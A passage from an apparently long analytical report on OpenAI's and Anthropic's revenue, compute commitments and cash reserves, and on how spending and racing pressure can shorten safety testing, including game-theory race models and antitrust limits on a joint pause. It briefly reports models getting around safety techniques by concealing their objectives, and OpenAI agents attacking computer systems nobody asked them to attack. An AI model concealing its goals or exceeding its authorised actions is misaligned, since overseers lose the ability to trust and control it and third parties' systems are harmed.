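September's run rate may also have been unusually high, because OpenAI released three models that month and a run rate taken just after a launch can include a burst of trial use. November's may have been low because American offices close for Thanksgiving. Quarterly sales can also rise while the run rate stays flat. Dina says OpenAI expects $35 billion of revenue for 2026, which leaves about $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter. That is 26% more than in the third quarter and equivalent to a steady run rate of about $50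 billion a year.

If growth resumes two months late, the damage is modest. In the invented example, a two-month delay turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 15. But nobody can yet tell a two-month delay from the start of a year-long one. OpenAI's results for the first quarter of 2027 will be a better test, because it expects revenue to triple that year.

OpenAI can afford to wait a while. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would cover the company's planned spending into 2029. But if the revenue run rate stays at $50 billion throughout 2027 and OpenAI spends as planned, its cash burn that year would be about $95 billion instead of $40 billion, and the money would run out in the spring of 2028. The $20 billion it is trying to raise would last less than three more months.

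Anthropic could survive flat sales for longer. With sales at their third-quarter pace, contracted compute bills, and about $30 billion a year of other costs, its $249 billion would last nearly four years. Both calculations are pessimistic, since either lab would cut spending long before its money ran out.

### Where the losses go next

When the invented lab pays only 80 of the 160 it owes in its third year, the provider re-rents the spare half of the capacity for 40 and receives 120. Suppose the provider spends 30 a year running the site and owes 100 in debt payments, so it had expected a profit of 30. With 120, it makes no profit and falls 10 short on its debt payments. If it can't re-rent the spare half, it falls 50 short. Whether lenders lose money therefore depends heavily on the rental price of chips, which is likely to fall when several labs are short of customers at once.

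Chip makers can suffer more than either, even though the lab owes them nothing. The provider now has twice the capacity the lab needs. If the lab's revenue doubles the following year, from 100 to 200, the installed chips can meet all of that demand, and the provider orders no new ones for this customer. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Equipment orders depend on how fast demand is growing, so they can collapse when growth slows.

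Investors seemed to follow the same chain on 4 December, the day after the Journal's report. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the chip designers Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) each lost about 8%. CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI, fell 12%. Oracle, which agreed in 2025 to supply OpenAI with roughly $300 billion of compute over about five years, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (Xinhua, 2026).

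OpenAI was only one cause. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% after the news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss a deadline for filing its accounts. Weak employment figures came out the same morning. A day earlier, senators had questioned Nvidia's newly reinstated chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that ended up in China.

OpenAI's influence was clearest in Tokyo, where trading ends before New York opens. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss that day after the OpenAI report, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Such moves can reverse quickly. In October, the report that OpenAI's run rate was $20 billion lower than people had thought helped push the Nasdaq down 1.25%, but technology futures recovered the next day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s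 $20bn?* (2026).

Anthropic's shares rose 4% on 4 December. If investors had feared a fall in demand for AI as a whole, Anthropic should have fallen too. The rise fits payment data from Ramp, which showed American businesses spending less with OpenAI in November and more with Anthropic. When customers switch from OpenAI to another lab, the industry still needs about as much compute, and the losses fall mainly on OpenAI and the companies that built for it. When customers spend less on AI overall, every lab has spare chips and nobody to rent them to.

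### Whether governments would step in

In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could help finance the purchase of AI chips. A guarantee would let companies borrow more, at lower rates. She soon wrote that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure. Altman added that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier labs, so if one failed, others would take its place.

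In a letter to the White House that October, OpenAI had nonetheless proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. Such a credit lowers the cost of building and is not a bailout, but it also moves some of the risk of overbuilding to taxpayers.

Sacks's argument works well if a lab fails because its rivals have better models, since the failed lab's customers can move within days and the rivals may need its chips. The argument works less well if every lab is short of customers, because no other lab will then want the failed lab's compute contracts. The losses would then go to cloud providers and their lenders, including the banks and insurers whose exposure the Federal Reserve studied in November 2026.

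A government worried about those lenders could protect them without saving the lab. In 2008 the US government rescued the insurer AIG because its failure would have hurt the banks that had bought protection from it, and AIG's shareholders lost nearly everything. Defence departments also use AI models, which gives governments another reason to keep a lab operating, though they could do that by arranging its sale.

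Critics of a guarantee object that it costs taxpayers money even if no lab ever fails. In the earlier example of a lab with a 10% chance of failing within a year, lenders charged 12.2% interest but would charge about 5% with a government guarantee. On $35 billion of debt, the lab would save $2.5 billion a year. Taxpayers would take on an expected loss of about $2.3 billion a year, even if the lab never defaulted and they never had to pay.

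Expecting a rescue can also do harm. In a contest like the game of chicken in Sterman and colleagues' simulation, a company backs down because it fears ruin. Labs and lenders that expect the government to step in have less to fear, so they build and lend more, and the shortfall is larger if demand comes late. Governments therefore have a good reason to rule out a rescue in advance, but they probably couldn't hold to that during a financial panic, when letting lenders fail would do immediate damage.

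The Federal Reserve may also be slow to cut interest rates, the usual first response to a market slump. On 4 December, traders saw a roughly 95% chance that it would raise rates the following week, even after a month in which American employers cut jobs.

### When demand outruns supply

A lab can also underestimate demand. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic had planned for its compute to grow tenfold in a year, and that its revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would multiply revenue by about 80. Anthropic's reported sales of $4.7 billion for the quarter are consistent with this growth, since a run rate that rose from $10 billion to $30 billion would average about $20 billion a year, or $5 billion in three months.

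Chang cited reports that the compute shortage had strained servers, made service unreliable and left customers without tokens. Amodei replied that planning for 80-fold growth would have been irrational, because a lab that did so and grew tenfold would have eight times as much compute as it needed. He was right about that year, since 80-fold growth from $10 billion would have meant $800 billion a year, and Anthropic's third-quarter pace was $68 billion.

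He also said that compute has a liquid market, so a lab with enough demand can find more within a month or two. Suppose the invented lab's demand arrives a year early, at 100, 200 and 400, and half its compute budget goes to serving customers. Serving the extra 350 of demand would cost 140 at the lab's contract prices for compute. If short-term compute costs 50% more, the lab pays 210, gains 140 and ends 150 ahead. If it finds no extra compute, it sells what it planned and still ends 10 ahead, as long as the customers it turns away don't persuade others to leave. A year's delay in demand would leave it 150 worse off than planned, so a lab that can rent at short notice does better to reserve too little than too much, as the stocking rule also implies.

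A shortage can also lead to a later glut. Anthropic's commitments kept rising in 2026 even as its revenue growth slowed. In its prospectus, quoted by Kahn, the company says it expects growth to "decline over time". If Anthropic sized its new contracts based on its spring growth, it may have made the same forecasting error as the managers in Sterman and Paich's experiment, who kept building until sales peaked.

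## How spending commitments affect safety and the pace of development

A lab that has ordered more compute than its current customers need is counting on its next model to bring in enough new customers to use the rest. Before releasing that model, the lab should test whether people can misuse it and whether it behaves as intended, but it has to keep paying for the compute during the tests.

### What a month of delay costs

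Suppose a new model would add $3 billion of sales a month and need $1.2 billion of compute to serve them. A lab that rents compute only as it needs it loses $1.8 billion if it holds the model back for a month of testing. A lab that has already contracted for the compute loses the full $3 billion, because it must pay for the compute either way. If it had correctly expected twice the sales and contracted for twice the compute, it would lose $6 billion. It can recover some of this loss by using the idle chips for research or for the tests. Anthropic's contracted payments average about $5.9 billion a month in the year to September 2027 and nearly $10 billion a month from then until the end of 2030.

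If a lab owes the same amount whether it releases a model in May or June, that bill should not, by itself, affect the decision. Spending commitments matter because they prevent the lab from cutting spending to offset part of the cost of a delay, and because they can leave it without enough cash to wait.

Competition makes delaying a release expensive even for a lab with no contracts. If rivals' progress cuts a model's earnings by 10% a month, a three-month delay loses the three highest-earning months, or 27% of the model's lifetime earnings. If earnings fall by 25% a month, the same delay loses 58%.

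### Why teams in a race cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI is unsafe, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and less if a rival does. This difference is the teams' "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

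When more teams compete, they usually take less care. A small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but it adds danger only if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals.

A close second also makes the leader less careful. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the highest level of precaution the leader can sustain equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. Above that level, the second team gains by cutting its own precautions and overtaking the leader. A leader ahead by 0.2 can sustain a precaution level of 0.2 when enmity is 1, and 0.4 when enmity is 0.5.

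The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which dropping all precautions is just enough to make up for the largest possible gap in capability. The percentages show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster risk if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
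| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained by carelessness. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model that also qualifies the finding that knowledge about capabilities is dangerous. In this model, teams race harder when they learn they are close and compete less when they learn they are far apart.

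*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models an AI race in which a firm's capability includes its talent, funds and other resources. Huge compute bills could make a race safer by limiting it to a few companies. They could also make it more dangerous by raising enmity, which is how much a lab loses if a rival wins, since a lab that would go bankrupt in second place has more to lose than one that would stay profitable.

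The model has a single race with one winner, whereas labs release several AI models a year and can lose customers over a careless release. Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

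*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants to test how people behave in such a race, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

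The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but players facing maximum risks of 60% and 90% behaved alike. Willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either. In unplanned follow-up analyses, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round by 80% to 90%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The players were not running companies, and they bore the danger themselves, whereas a lab's mistakes can also hurt the public.

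### Anthropic under pressure

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). He connected the pressure to keeping up tenfold annual growth. That month Anthropic also removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, cited competition rather than compute bills, saying that stopping made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

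Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments, Kahn reports. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its model development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. However, lawyers write a prospectus to protect a company from lawsuits, so its tone is weak evidence of what managers would do.

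Testing may also take longer as models improve. Anthropic discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company says its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". If careful tests take longer while monthly bills rise, each release costs more to check properly.

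New shareholders are another source of pressure. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. But these shareholders can't vote the managers out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in the company generally chooses most of the directors, and the law requires the company to weigh its mission against investors' returns. Unhappy shareholders can still push down the share price by selling.

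### What holding back Mythos showed

The best evidence that a lab can resist commercial pressure is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. These organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and that withholding it had hurt Anthropic commercially.

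Sceptics call such caution marketing, and Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that existential risk serves as Anthropic's marketing department. The concern about Mythos had some basis, though. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

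Nobody has published the cost of the restriction, but it was probably low because of the timing. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, and it was already short of compute. A lab with no spare chips gives up little by not selling one more model. The restriction was also short, because Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Most of its compute contracts were still to come. Holding back a model for a long time while chips sat idle would be a harder test of a lab's willingness to restrict it.

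As another example, Amodei said in the same interview that Anthropic cut off access to its models in China, which cost it several hundred million dollars when that was a significant part of its revenue.

Anthropic can now afford a longer delay. Its sales grew by a little over $5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If it had held back every improvement behind that growth for the whole quarter, it would have lost sales equal to about 2% of the $249 billion it had after its listing. OpenAI's sales growth in the same quarter was about 2.5% of its reported $130 billion. Neither lab would need to rush a release by a few weeks to pay its bills. The larger danger is that customers leave during the wait and investors then offer less for the shares, as some investors have threatened to do since OpenAI's sales stalled.

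### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models from months to days. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, which could explain some of the change. A year earlier, Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on controlling very capable AI, had resigned from OpenAI. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. The race can also hold back safety research because that research needs the same chips that labs use to serve customers and develop the next model.

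OpenAI's plan to judge itself by "time-discounted revenue" would add to the pressure, because each week of testing would lower the score.

Google is a useful comparison because its other businesses can pay for its data centres. It had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept it from the public, partly for fear of harming its reputation. It announced a public rival, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google didn't need chatbot revenue to pay its bills, so competition can hurry a lab even without large spending commitments. These cases can't show how much commitments add to this pressure, because OpenAI and Anthropic have faced strong rivals and growing bills at the same time.

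### The attempt to slow down together

Anthropic argues for a joint slowdown on the grounds that a lab that stops alone mostly changes who is in front. In June 2026 it said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A post on the forum LessWrong, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, replies that this ignores other effects of a lone pause and points out that Mythos seemed to serve as a wake-up call. Anthropic could lawfully test this claim by pausing alone, but it would bear all the losses.

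American competition law makes a joint pause much harder. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. A pause works only if labs commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, and these steps would prove that an agreement exists. Safety may be no defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks an arrangement in which each lab signs separately with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, and that a law requiring labs to stop at set danger thresholds would largely remove the problem.

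Amodei raised the question again in September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that the matter was urgent because AI was speeding up AI research and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some of their safety talks.

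Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, agreed with the call within hours, according to Trent. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

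On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to improve competing products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. The complaint cites no leaked documents and describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Publicly agreeing that slowing down would be good is not a contract to do it, so the case may depend on what the companies agreed during their weeks of joint work.

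The subscribers' theory makes economic sense even if the labs are sincere. In Amodei's example, a lab loses $7 billion in the year it spends $10 billion on its next model. If it and its rivals all agreed to spend only $1 billion, it would make a $2 billion profit, but its customers would wait longer for better models. Existing compute contracts would limit the harm to customers, since labs would have spare research chips and an incentive to use them to offer cheaper service.

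Critics also doubt the labs' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to list its shares. A leader gains more than its rivals from an agreement that preserves their current positions. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

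In his second essay, published that month, Amodei still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Such limits would bind every American lab at once, but not labs in China.

### Whether weak demand would make labs more careful

A shortfall in demand could slow the race because labs would have less money for training. Some would sell or drop out, as Inflection and Adept did, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer competitors is usually safer. A leading lab that was further ahead could also take more care.

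If demand falls short, the cheapest use for idle chips is research, so new models might arrive faster until the computing contracts end. Safety staff bring in no sales, so their jobs are easy to cut, and a lab that needs a successful model to raise money has a strong reason to shorten its tests. The danger is probably greatest when a lab has fallen slightly behind, because it can still hope to catch up by being less careful.

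Evidence from older industries points to the second possibility. Nancy Rose studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and other safety incidents, with a stronger link among smaller carriers. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that worker injuries rose when companies had more debt or unexpectedly lost cash. Both studies relied on records of accidents or injuries, and AI labs publish no comparable record of near misses or testing time.

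There is almost no direct evidence on whether frontier labs cut safety work when their sales weaken. OpenAI's sales had been flat for only two months by the end of November 2026, and nothing public shows whether it changed its testing as a result. Outside evaluators with employee-level access could see whether a lab was making such cuts, but the public would learn of it only if the lab let them publish their findings.
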